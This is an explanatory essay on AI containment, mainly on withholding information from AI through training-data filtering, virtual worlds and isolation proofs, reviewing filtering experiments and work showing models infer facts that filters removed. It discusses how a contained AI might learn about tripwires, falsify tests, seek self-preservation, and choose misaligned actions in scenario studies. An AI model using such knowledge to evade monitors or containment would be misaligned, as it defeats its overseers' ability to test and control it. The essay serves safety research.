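# Light, medium and heavy containment of AI: filtering data, virtual worlds and provable isolation from information

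## The three levels of containment and the information they withhold

Containment, also called AI boxing or confinement, means putting barriers around an AI so that people can test it safely before they know its goals or capabilities. Most work on containment concerns what the AI might do to the outside world, such as copying itself to other computers. A smaller part concerns what the AI might learn about the outside world, such as who built it, what hardware it runs on and what its testers are looking for. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes three levels of restriction on that knowledge. Light containment filters sensitive material out of the data the AI receives. Medium containment lets the AI interact only with a virtual world or a well-defined formal domain. Heavy containment requires a proof that the AI's whole virtual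 world reveals nothing significant about the world outside it.

Babcock and colleagues, at Cornell, Montreal and Louisville, had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI that performs about as well as a person at most cognitive tasks. They start from a theory that an AI with almost any goal will tend to acquire certain subgoals, such as preserving itself, improving itself and gathering resources. If the theory is right, an unsafe AI has reason to falsify its own tests, hide copies of itself in hardware and mislead the people watching it. If the theory is wrong, they say, it may still serve as a sort of upper bound on the difficulty of the problem. Developers cannot learn whether the system is safe without running it, and running it may not be safe. Containment is meant to get them through that stage, and Babcock and colleagues do not regard it as a long-term solution. An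 AI that had learned what people value, and that helped its makers find and fix its faults, would need no container, but experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try.

Testing also supplies a reason for withholding information that has little to do with escape. An AI that knows what a test measures may be able to pass it without having the quality that the testers are after. Babcock, in slides for a talk titled *The AGI Containment Problem*, lists scoring well on tests among the things that AIs with many different goals would want. This is part of the reason why an air gap, the physical disconnection of a computer from the internet, does not satisfy Babcock and colleagues: it does nothing to protect the integrity of the tests or the monitoring. They would add internal barriers, which could also keep the AI from learning what tripwires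 surround it. (A tripwire is a monitor that shuts the AI down when it detects signs of danger.)

### Effects going out and knowledge coming in

A barrier can stop effects from getting out or knowledge from getting in. An ordinary sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can run without touching the rest of the computer, mainly stops effects from getting out.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report from May 2026, describes a current example of containment. It covers products in which Anthropic's Claude models run code and work with a user's files. The stated aim is to limit what Claude can do, through sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing network traffic, so that any failure does limited damage. The first version of Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, ran Claude inside a full virtual machine, which is a simulated computer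 with its own operating system and file system. Claude could see only two folders on the user's real computer, one that the user had chosen and one that held settings. These measures don't remove anything Claude learned in training, which may well include how virtual machines work and what kind of company Anthropic is.

The two directions sometimes overlap. Anthropic keeps the user's passwords and keys outside the virtual machine so that nobody can steal them from inside it. This limits what the AI knows in order to limit what can get out. According to Anthropic, Claude was also unaware that it was in a sandbox in the first version of Cowork, because the whole agent ran as an ordinary user of the virtual machine. The company later moved the software that runs Claude outside the virtual machine, because any startup failure in the machine had made the product unusable. It judged the effect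 on security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still controlled what Claude's code could reach. Claude's ignorance of the sandbox had been a by-product of the design that Anthropic did not need for security.

*Containment Verification* (2026) takes the outward direction as far as mathematical proof. It concerns the layer of ordinary software that passes an AI's actions on to the world. If that layer accepts only a narrow set of action types, one can prove that no action outside the policy will cross it. Because the proof is about fixed code, it does not weaken as the AI becomes more capable. It can fail only if the running software departs from the specification or the specification leaves something out. A considerable advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know what the AI knows. But it does not cover the content of what the AI is allowed to send, including its truthfulness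 or people's resistance to being persuaded by it. An AI that may write to a person can influence that person through the text, and how well it can do so depends on what it knows about people in general and about that person in particular. The inward direction therefore matters even when the outward barrier is perfect.

Several authors have recognised both directions without giving them equal attention. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for isolating malicious models using hardware and system software, describes the AI box of earlier writers as a limit on what a model "could learn and do". The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists "information in-leaking" as a weakness of confinement separate from attacks on hardware, because an AI exposed to information about the external world might use it to find vulnerabilities. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence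 13*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats limits on information as a form of "stunting", or holding down an AI's capabilities. The summary also warns that a strong AI may infer much from what appears to be little access to information.

### From leakproofing to three strategies

The three levels grew out of a discussion in philosophy. In 2010 David Chalmers considered keeping advanced AI in a virtual world from which nothing could leak, and concluded that information would also have to be kept from leaking in. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to formalise this problem, which he called the confinement problem, a term from computer security. He proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while still letting people benefit from it. Much of that work dealt with communication between the AI and its keepers, including how much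 they could safely let it say.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy then moved the subject towards practical security engineering. Their first joint paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), examined what a container would need for developers to test systems of unknown motivation inside it. One of its concerns was unintended input. An AI can learn things that nobody decided to tell it from a deleted file it can still recover, or from data that persists from one test to the next. The 2017 guidelines divide containment into seven subproblems. One is managing sensitive information, where the three strategies for information are described in a few short paragraphs.

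The light strategy is to avoid giving the AI access to sensitive information. Because this includes many kinds of data, a researcher might accidentally share some as part of a larger dataset. Babcock and colleagues suggest that something like a content filter could help catch it, but that the researcher would still make the final decision about what to share.

The medium strategy aims to keep the AI from concluding that it is running as a particular piece of software in the world. The AI interacts only with a virtual environment, or with some computationally well-defined domain, that contains as few embedded clues as possible about what lies outside. An embedded clue is any feature of the domain from which the AI could infer something about its makers or their world. Because the standard is "as few as possible", a medium design may contain some clues and still qualify.

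The heavy strategy has two parts. First, all of the AI's computations would have to take place inside the virtual world, along with its actions, rewards and sensory input. In an ordinary simulation, the AI's program runs on real hardware beside the simulated world, and the AI could learn something from how that hardware behaves. Second, there would have to be a theoretical guarantee that a full description of the virtual world does not contain enough information to deduce anything significant about the world outside. Because the guarantee covers a full description, it would hold however clever the AI was, even if it had discovered everything in its world. Babcock and colleagues write that obtaining such guarantees "may not be tractable". They also leave the word "significant" undefined, and in their view this is the one part of the information problem with much mathematical depth.

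### What the labels measure

The scale behind light, medium and heavy containment changed between the two papers. *The AGI Containment Problem* grades containment by the burden it places on developers. Babcock's slides define the first two levels in the same way. Light containment is for teams who will use the software as long as it stays out of their way, and medium is for teams willing to accept a large but reasonable burden. The slides define heavy containment by the strength of its protection, as "for when nothing but a provable guarantee of security will do".

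The 2017 guidelines add the strength of the adversary to the definition. Babcock and colleagues begin with a superintelligent AI, which one must assume can use any theoretically possible exploit. Heavy containment is what one can be confident would hold against such an AI. They define light and medium containment mostly by what developers will tolerate, though they pair each with a weaker kind of AI. Developers who think they are far from human-level AI will accept only simple and convenient measures. Developers who know they may be close to it will accept costs that stay within the same order of magnitude, but in a competitive race they would fall behind if they adopted heavy measures.

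| Level | Cost to developers | AI in view | General examples | Strategy for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Small; simple and convenient to use | Less than human-level, or a breakthrough that nobody has noticed yet | Firewalls, software sandboxes, hardware virtualisation | Filter sensitive material out of the data |
| Medium | Noticeable, within the same order of magnitude | Potentially human-level | Keeping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; outside supervision; specialised hardware | Allow contact only with a virtual or formal domain that holds few clues |
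| Heavy | Very high | Superintelligent | A few yes/no answers in shuffled order; running the AI under encryption; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Prove that the virtual world reveals nothing significant about the outside |

Ranking containment by how much it hinders researchers gives the same order as ranking it by strength only if stronger protection always hinders them more. Babcock and colleagues mention an exception, a reliable mechanism that slows nothing down but does not work with the researchers' preferred tools. They would call it medium until someone fixes the compatibility problem, and presumably light after that, although its strength would not have changed.

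DeepMind's Atari-playing AI, which they say is "arguably" already an instance of medium containment for information, is harder to classify. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, had built a program that learned to play old video games from the images on the screen and the score. Restricting the program to a virtual domain did not hinder the project, because the games were the whole task. By that measure, this is light containment. It hardly counts as containment at all if judged by the adversary, since the program has no plans for its researchers to frustrate. It fits the medium label only because of the technique, which limits the program to observing and acting on a game.

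Conversely, filtering, the light technique, can be inconvenient for any developer. A filter broad enough to remove everything that might help an AI understand people or machines would also remove most of what makes a language model useful. For withholding information, it is therefore safest to read the three labels as names of techniques. How inconvenient each one is, and how capable an AI it could hold, depends on the AI and the job.

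### Which information is sensitive

Babcock and colleagues observe that in ordinary security work, people mostly know which information they have to protect, such as passwords, medical records and plans. This is much less clear with a contained AI, because any description of the obstacles it faces might help it.

Their first group of examples is direct. It includes personal information about the researchers and books on psychology, negotiation or salesmanship, all of which bear on the people who guard the AI. It also includes books on cybersecurity and the manuals for the software and hardware the AI runs on. The second group is indirect, and they expect a slightly more sophisticated AI to be able to use it. Works of literature could teach the AI psychology, and texts on computing, engineering or physics could teach it about its surroundings. They also think an AI able to perform experiments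 may work out its environment that way, as humanity did, which no list of texts can cover.

So the more capable the AI, the more information counts as sensitive. This is a problem for a method meant to test AIs of unknown ability. To decide whether a physics textbook is safe to include, a researcher has to estimate how much the AI could do with it, which is one of the things the test was supposed to reveal. *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) credits Bishop (2018) with the related point that someone has to identify in advance what knowledge containment must restrict, without being able to interact directly with the mind in question.

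Small technical details are harder to classify than books. Suppose a contained AI writes a program that crashes, and it receives the error log to fix the fault. The log includes a date and time, a file path containing a researcher's user name, the version number of a software library and the name of a graphics driver. The user name is personal information, and the driver narrows down what the hardware could be. A reader who knows the published lists of software flaws can use the version number to identify which ones might apply. A series of such logs shows when the researchers work and how long they leave between runs.

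Replacing the date and the user name in the log with placeholders is better than withholding the log, which the AI needs to do its job. The replacement has almost no downside and leaves the description of the fault intact. The version number is harder to remove, because an outdated library may be the reason for the crash. The researcher has to weigh a small disclosure against a failed task, and no general definition of sensitive information can settle that choice. Babcock lists accurate log files and debug information among the requirements for a good container, since the developers need them, but the same log leaks information if the AI can read it. If a copy stays on the disk until the next test, it becomes one of the unintended inputs that worried Babcock and colleagues in 2016.

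The name of a test can be sensitive too. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports experiments on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the AI has to discover by playing. The experimenters run the AI in an isolated environment and do not tell it that the task comes from ARC-AGI-3 or which game it faces. They tightened these conditions after earlier versions of the set-up revealed too much. This is partly to give the model fewer cues for recalling anything about the benchmark that it may have memorised in training. The experimenters acknowledge that a model could still recognise a game from what it observes. An identifier of a few characters contains no information about security or psychology and is sensitive only in combination with what the AI already knows, so a filter that judges each item by itself could easily let it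 through.

### Why the authors do not regard this as obscurity

Security engineers use "security through obscurity" to criticize a system that is safe only while attackers don't know how it works. Attackers usually find out, because they can buy the product and take it apart, search for documents, bribe an employee or compare notes, and the defender doesn't control any of these.

Babcock and colleagues accept that hiding information from a contained AI superficially resembles this mistake. They see a difference, however, because researchers control all the information the AI learns from. The AI cannot go to a library or hire an informant, so hiding things from it is more feasible than keeping secrets in a system that is already out in the world.

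The claim is only that hiding information is more feasible, not that it is enough. The rest of the guidelines call for layers of dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one does not open the whole container, and withholding information would be one protection among others. The exception for experiments also applies here, because an AI that works something out for itself has not learned it from a source the researchers control.

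A second objection to obscurity, which the argument answers less easily, is that secret designs escape criticism, so their flaws survive. Babcock and colleagues hold that good security comes only with time and careful review by many independent experts. The natural solution is to publish the design for people and withhold it from the AI, which works as long as the AI does not read what people publish. But *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* is freely available on the web, even though it meets its own definition of sensitive information by discussing tripwires, sandboxing tools and their known weaknesses.

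This doesn't matter for a program that learns from game screens, but it matters somewhat for a language model, which receives information by three routes. The first is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reflect whatever helps with prediction, including many facts about the world. The second is later training, in which the developer adjusts the same weights with a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of material, such as model answers, ratings of the model's own replies, and tasks with automatic scoring. This can teach the model both facts and habits, such as its own name and the sort of answer that its graders prefer. The third is the text that the model reads in use, often called its context,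 which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and documents, and results from tools. Anthropic names web search, plugins and connectors to outside services as sources of such text that the developer does not control, and notes that a growing share of it, such as saved memory, persists from one session to the next. What a model learns by the first two routes stays in the weights for every later conversation, whereas the context is lost when the session ends unless the product saves it.

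The premise that researchers control everything the AI learns from is truer of some of these routes than others. Developers choose the pretraining collection, but it is far too large for anyone to read, so their control depends on how well software sorts it. They can inspect the material for later training much more closely. Once the model is in use, they control nearly everything it sees in a closed laboratory test, but little of what it sees when it searches the web. A sandbox built around a finished model can control only the context. Developers have to exclude the manuals, the psychology books or the containment literature before pretraining begins if they want to keep them out of the weights.

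## Light containment: filtering what the AI is trained on

Since 2025, several groups have built software to remove a subject from pretraining data, trained models on the remaining text and measured the difference. Most of them wanted to stop people from misusing a model, for example to make a weapon or break into computers. Their experiments are good evidence about whether a developer can keep a chosen subject out of a model's weights, but only indirect evidence about whether a developer can keep a model ignorant of its own situation, which is the purpose of light containment. The main trial that removed text about AI itself, in 2026, measured how the model behaved and didn't test what it knew.

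### Building a filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete filtering pipeline and gives its error rates. The researchers, from EleutherAI (a research group that publishes its models openly), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. As a harmless stand-in, they used the kind of knowledge covered by WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by specialists.

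The first step is to choose the topic, which in practice means collecting examples. WMDP had gathered 24,453 papers containing the unwanted knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. Nearly all of these examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in a lecture transcript, an exam or a news article. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms so that the filter would learn to recognise them too.

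The second step is a keyword screen. A language model went through 15,231 of the unwanted papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely occur in general text, then checked each term again individually. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled biology papers were in unwanted ones. This left 6,178 terms, from names of obscure viruses to common scientific words such as "bioinformatics". About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. Looking up words takes little compute, so the more compute-intensive check is used only on the remaining 8%.

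That check is a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a document is of the unwanted kind. O'Brien and colleagues made theirs by training a small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents. Many documents were too long for the model to process at once, so the pipeline split them into chunks and dropped the whole document if any chunk scored too high.

The developer then has to set a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, so their filter removed any document the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of being unwanted. That threshold removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training, compared with about 2% at a threshold of 0.5. The right threshold depends on how many harmless documents the developer is willing to lose to catch one more harmful one.

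Training on less text may itself make a model worse, so developers replace the documents they remove. In one version of the pipeline, the replacements were documents that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the collection about the same.

Finally, the developer trains a new model from scratch on the filtered collection and compares it with one trained on the original. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), trained on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Even the filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation required for training. Training is the main expense. The computing contract for all the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000, although the models were far smaller than commercial ones. If testing shows that the filter missed something,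 the developer has to pay for training again or try to suppress the knowledge in the trained model.

### What small error rates amount to

Two numbers measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of sensitive documents it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents it removes by mistake.

Suppose a collection holds 10 billion documents, of which 1 million, or 1 in 10,000, are sensitive. A filter with 99% recall catches 990,000 of them and misses the other 10,000. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also discards about 100 million harmless documents. Even though both error rates are only 1%, about one in every hundred documents it removes is sensitive, because harmless documents outnumber sensitive ones by about 10,000 to one.

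A second filter can recover most of the harmless documents, but it also lets more sensitive ones through. Suppose a classifier re-examines everything the first filter flagged, with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on that material. The number of harmless documents lost would fall from 100 million to about 5 million. The classifier would also release 49,500 sensitive documents that the first filter had caught, so nearly 60,000 would now reach the model. A developer would therefore add the second filter only if they cared more about usefulness than secrecy.

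The keyword screen that O'Brien and colleagues built shows the same pattern. In their test, it caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but about 42% of what it flagged was harmless. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly half of the harmless documents in the test, most of which were about biology. It flagged only 8.42% of documents in the whole web collection, because most web pages have nothing to do with biology. A filter's false-positive rate therefore depends on the collection it is applied to, and is highest for the subjects closest to the forbidden one.

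Whether 10,000 missed documents matter depends on what is in them. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering can still work when many of the labels are wrong, provided that the model has enough pretraining. They were trying to remove ability in a whole field, medicine, which a model presumably builds up from many documents. If containment instead depends on hiding how a particular tripwire works, a few clear descriptions among the 10,000 could be enough to reveal it.

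### Removing knowledge of weapons

The original WMDP biology questions are a flawed test of what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second format, cloze, in which the model rates each possible answer separately and cannot compare the options. The table gives the results for an unfiltered model and for four combinations of filters. "Keywords" means that the filter removed everything the keyword screen flagged, and "both" means that the classifier made the final decision. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

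| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in last stage | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Both | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Both | Both | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Both | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

In the cloze format, every filtered model did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, the filters removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests that still helped after the questions were pruned, and some may come from real knowledge in documents the filters missed.

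General ability hardly changed. The strictest filter lowered scores by half a percentage point on average, and by 1.7 points on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects. Two of the combinations appear to have improved the model, but most of the gain comes from a single test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, so this is weak evidence that filtering makes models better. The models were also weak by design. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard WMDP questions, and none of the models had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

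The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed material for up to 10,000 training steps when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of it. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining failed much sooner. One rapidly lost its effect under further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The experiment was about outsiders who download a model and alter it, but the Wikipedia result also matters to a laboratory that keeps its model contained. Such a laboratory will continue training the model for other purposes and needs to know that this will not accidentally undo the filtering.

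Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of recognising such material. The most accurate was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, a written description of what to look for. Running it on a whole pretraining collection was too expensive, so they used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which had scored nearly as well.

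With that filter, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction in the model's lead over chance. They chose a threshold that caused no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities. A filter that was too aggressive mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the one they were removing.

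Chen and colleagues also tried having the large model check whatever the small one had flagged. This two-step filter should have been more precise, but a model trained on the data it filtered scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers had measured their classifiers on synthetic documents written by a language model, and they suspect that real pretraining documents are too different from these. Recall measured on synthetic documents may therefore be a poor guide to recall on the web.

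While both of these teams removed whole documents, Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, so they could keep the rest of a long article that had one unwanted passage. For the same loss of medical ability, this damaged other abilities less than removing documents did. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. For their largest models, a developer training on the filtered data would need about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same medical ability as without filtering. This is encouraging for light containment, since one might have expected bigger models to make better use of whatever the filter missed.

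### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering had a less encouraging result in a commercial release in October 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model, for anyone to download. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever succeeds at those tasks, but kept general coding. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

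The company also tested a version trained without the cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to get code of its choice to run. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

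The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about 48 of the 57 percentage points the uncut version had gained over K3. Maier notes that its 81% success rate is still high for a model anyone can download.

The effect was probably small for two reasons. First, K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot of further training, and by Maier's account Moonshot removed security material from the later stages, so whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining would still have been in the weights. Second, hacking depends less on rare facts than the biology questions do. A model that can find the mistakes in a large program can do much of the work of attacking it, and Moonshot wanted to keep that ability.

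O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Filtering worked for precise scientific facts, which come from a small part of the training data. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge, so removing documents does little to prevent it. Hacking seems to fall in between, because it uses some specialised facts and a lot of general ability.

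The same distinction helps predict what light containment could achieve. The design of a laboratory's monitoring system is a precise fact that few documents contain, so a filter has a reasonable chance of removing it. Understanding how people think is more like general coding ability, because a model can learn it from almost anything people write. Of the filters that target misuse, Moonshot's comes closest to containment, since an AI could use hacking skill against its own container. That filter also left more ability in place than the others did.

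### Filtering text about AI

Proposals to hide AI research from AI are older than these experiments. *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends removing documents that could teach a model how it works internally and how people detect and neutralise misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with its developers' aims. The crudest version would drop the main AI safety forums and the machine-learning papers on a large preprint server. The post predicts large gains in safety with almost no loss of general ability. That may hold for a model that answers questions about history or writes letters, but it is much less likely for one that has to help with machine-learning research, since the filter would remove that field's literature.

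Chen and colleagues suggest a narrower target at the end of their work on weapons. They would remove research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive, sabotage or cheat on its training, and documents that encourage such behaviour. A model trained without them might be less able to do these things and less inclined to try. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on how much popular pretraining datasets discuss AI safety, including protocols for controlling and evaluating AI. The hope is to train models without that knowledge and see how their behaviour changes. Such filtering is closer to the original idea of light containment than filtering out information about weapons.

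Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the main trial so far in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested whether a model trained on many stories and papers about treacherous AI becomes more likely to act treacherously, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Their filter used a list of terms to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the data in the last stage. They replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents, then trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

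They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misaligned action always offered the AI something useful for many aims, such as resources or protection from being shut down. On scenarios drawn from articles, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On scenarios drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%.

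So removing text about AI changed how the model answered when told that it was an AI. But the unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% that choosing at random between two options would give. The result may partly reflect a small model's lack of a firm preference. If so, the filter let a mild good tendency appear more than it removed a bad one.

Adding text worked better than removing it. Tice and colleagues added artificial documents in which AIs face high-stakes choices and behave well to the unfiltered collection, making up about 1% of the total. The rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on the article questions, and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, for which they had written no matching documents. Most of the benefit survived later training. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34%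 for the model trained on the unfiltered collection alone. Adding the documents to a filtered collection gave about the same result as adding them to the unfiltered one. The additions lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

It makes sense for a developer who cares only about behaviour to add good examples and leave out the filter. But the examples weaken containment, because they describe AIs that face deception, power-seeking and shutdown, and a model trained on them learns a good deal about what its developers worry about. A developer who wants the model to know little about its situation would have to give up the examples, which work better than filtering, or write them so that they reveal nothing about real laboratories and tests.

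The main questions in the scenarios were also about what an AI would do, not what the model knew. A model might choose either the aligned or the misaligned action, however much it knows about how laboratories test AI. The filter was also supposed to leave basic knowledge about AI in place. A trial of light containment would need a second set of questions to test what the model knows about its developers, its hardware and its tests, as WMDP does for biology.

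### Who decides, and what gets past them

Babcock and colleagues had the researcher make the final decision about what to share. In a modern pipeline, company managers choose the topic, specialists supply the examples, a language model may propose the keywords, and an engineer sets the threshold. Each choice determines what happens to millions of documents that none of these people will read. The examples alone can be expensive. The WMDP paper puts the cost of its data and questions at more than $200,000. No comparable collection of labelled examples exists for "anything that would help an AI understand its container".

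It is hard to check what a filter has missed. Chen and colleagues read samples of what their filter had flagged and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove. A developer can find false positives this way, but not the documents that the filter failed to flag. In the worked example above, the 10,000 missed documents are among 9.9 billion that passed, or roughly one in a million. A reviewer who read a thousand passed documents every day for a year would probably not find any of them. Questioning the finished model is more practical, but the developer can only do that after paying for the training.

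Outsiders can rarely judge these decisions. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI attributes this secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. The article cites one partial exception, OpenAI's statement that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the data for its open-weight model. Some secrecy is justified, because a precise description of a filter could also help people find the material it removes. The removed documents are even more sensitive, because filtering gathers scattered material in one place, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release theirs.

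Babcock and colleagues had feared that sensitive data could slip in as part of a larger dataset, and this clearly happened at Moonshot. Maier recounts that the company noticed its model's ability to find and exploit flaws kept rising during later training. It traced the rise to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement-learning mix. Moonshot found the source because it was measuring the skill, and a developer who has no test for a subject is unlikely to notice when material on it enters the training data.

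Material for later training needs the same screening as the pretraining text. Before training their models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, O'Brien and colleagues ran the keyword screen on those documents in case some contained the biology they had removed. A list of English terms will still miss the same facts in another language, and a rule that requires two terms will pass a document that contains only one.

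Even a perfect filter controls only what a model learns in training, not what it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 new biology questions, each based on the summary of a research paper. They tested their models on these questions with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary, even though they had never learned the subject. A search tool that finds the right page would have the same effect. Circuit breaking worked better. This is a form of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, so that it has trouble using a passage even when the passage contains the answer. But none of the defenses the team tested held up when a model was both trained further on the removed material and given a passage to read.

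O'Brien and colleagues can offer some reassurance about misuse, because a model adds little if a person could find the same dangerous information with a search engine. This argument does not apply to containment, which aims to keep the information from the model itself. A filtered model with free access to the web can look up whatever the filter removed, so filtering makes sense as containment only when the developer also restricts search tools and supplied documents.

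A model's ability to use supplied text also has an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights and connect the model to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. A laboratory could likewise leave hardware manuals out of a contained AI's training data and supply a single page when a task requires it. A researcher can read one page before handing it over, which is the kind of discretion Babcock and colleagues had in mind.

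## What a model can work out from data that passed the filter

A model can still learn a fact after developers try to remove every document that states it from the training data. The filter may miss one of those documents, or many documents that are harmless individually may together imply the fact. The data may also pass on a trait, such as a preference or a skill, without any visible sign of it.

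A more accurate filter misses fewer documents, but it does little about implied facts or hidden traits, because no single document looks worth removing. Suppose a laboratory removes every document that names the maker of its AI chips. The collection may still include a supplier's sales figures, a local news story about a new data centre, and job advertisements requiring experience with a particular programming tool. A person who read all three could probably name the maker. A language model also processes all three during training, but separately and without being asked to compare them.

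### Naming a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that a model can put such clues together anyway. It calls this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, "out-of-context" because the evidence appears only in the training data and not in the text the model is given when it answers. Evans (2026) writes in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it, so they look for examples that the model is very unlikely to have memorised.

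Treutlein and colleagues used made-up names for this reason. They gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337". They wrote thousands of short training examples, each giving the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a real one. In one example, City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it on a very large circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city leaves about two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually shows which point is correct. To rule out easy solutions, the researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away. They also added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

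They trained ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 of these examples, about 5,000 for each coded city. No example named the city behind a code. They then asked the models what City 50337 was, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. On average, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. The models could also use the answer to pick the city's local food from a list, which required working out the country because the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. They gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

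GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the same task when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. So the models probably worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and solving the problem when asked. A laboratory that monitors what a model writes would therefore not see this reasoning.

The individual clues can be weak. In another task, the models trained on single flips of coins that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' direct answers were not very accurate, but the researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities given by 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

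Models trained on the inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions could write down most of the functions, but struggled when a function both multiplied and added. When the data mixed two functions without naming either, the models identified the pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to draw such inferences where safety was at stake, since these would have to be much more complex. The training data had also made the task easy, with thousands of tidy examples about five cities and a code name to attach the answer to, whereas clues about a laboratory's chips would be scattered among billions of irrelevant documents. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task on which both were tested.

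### Evidence from newer models

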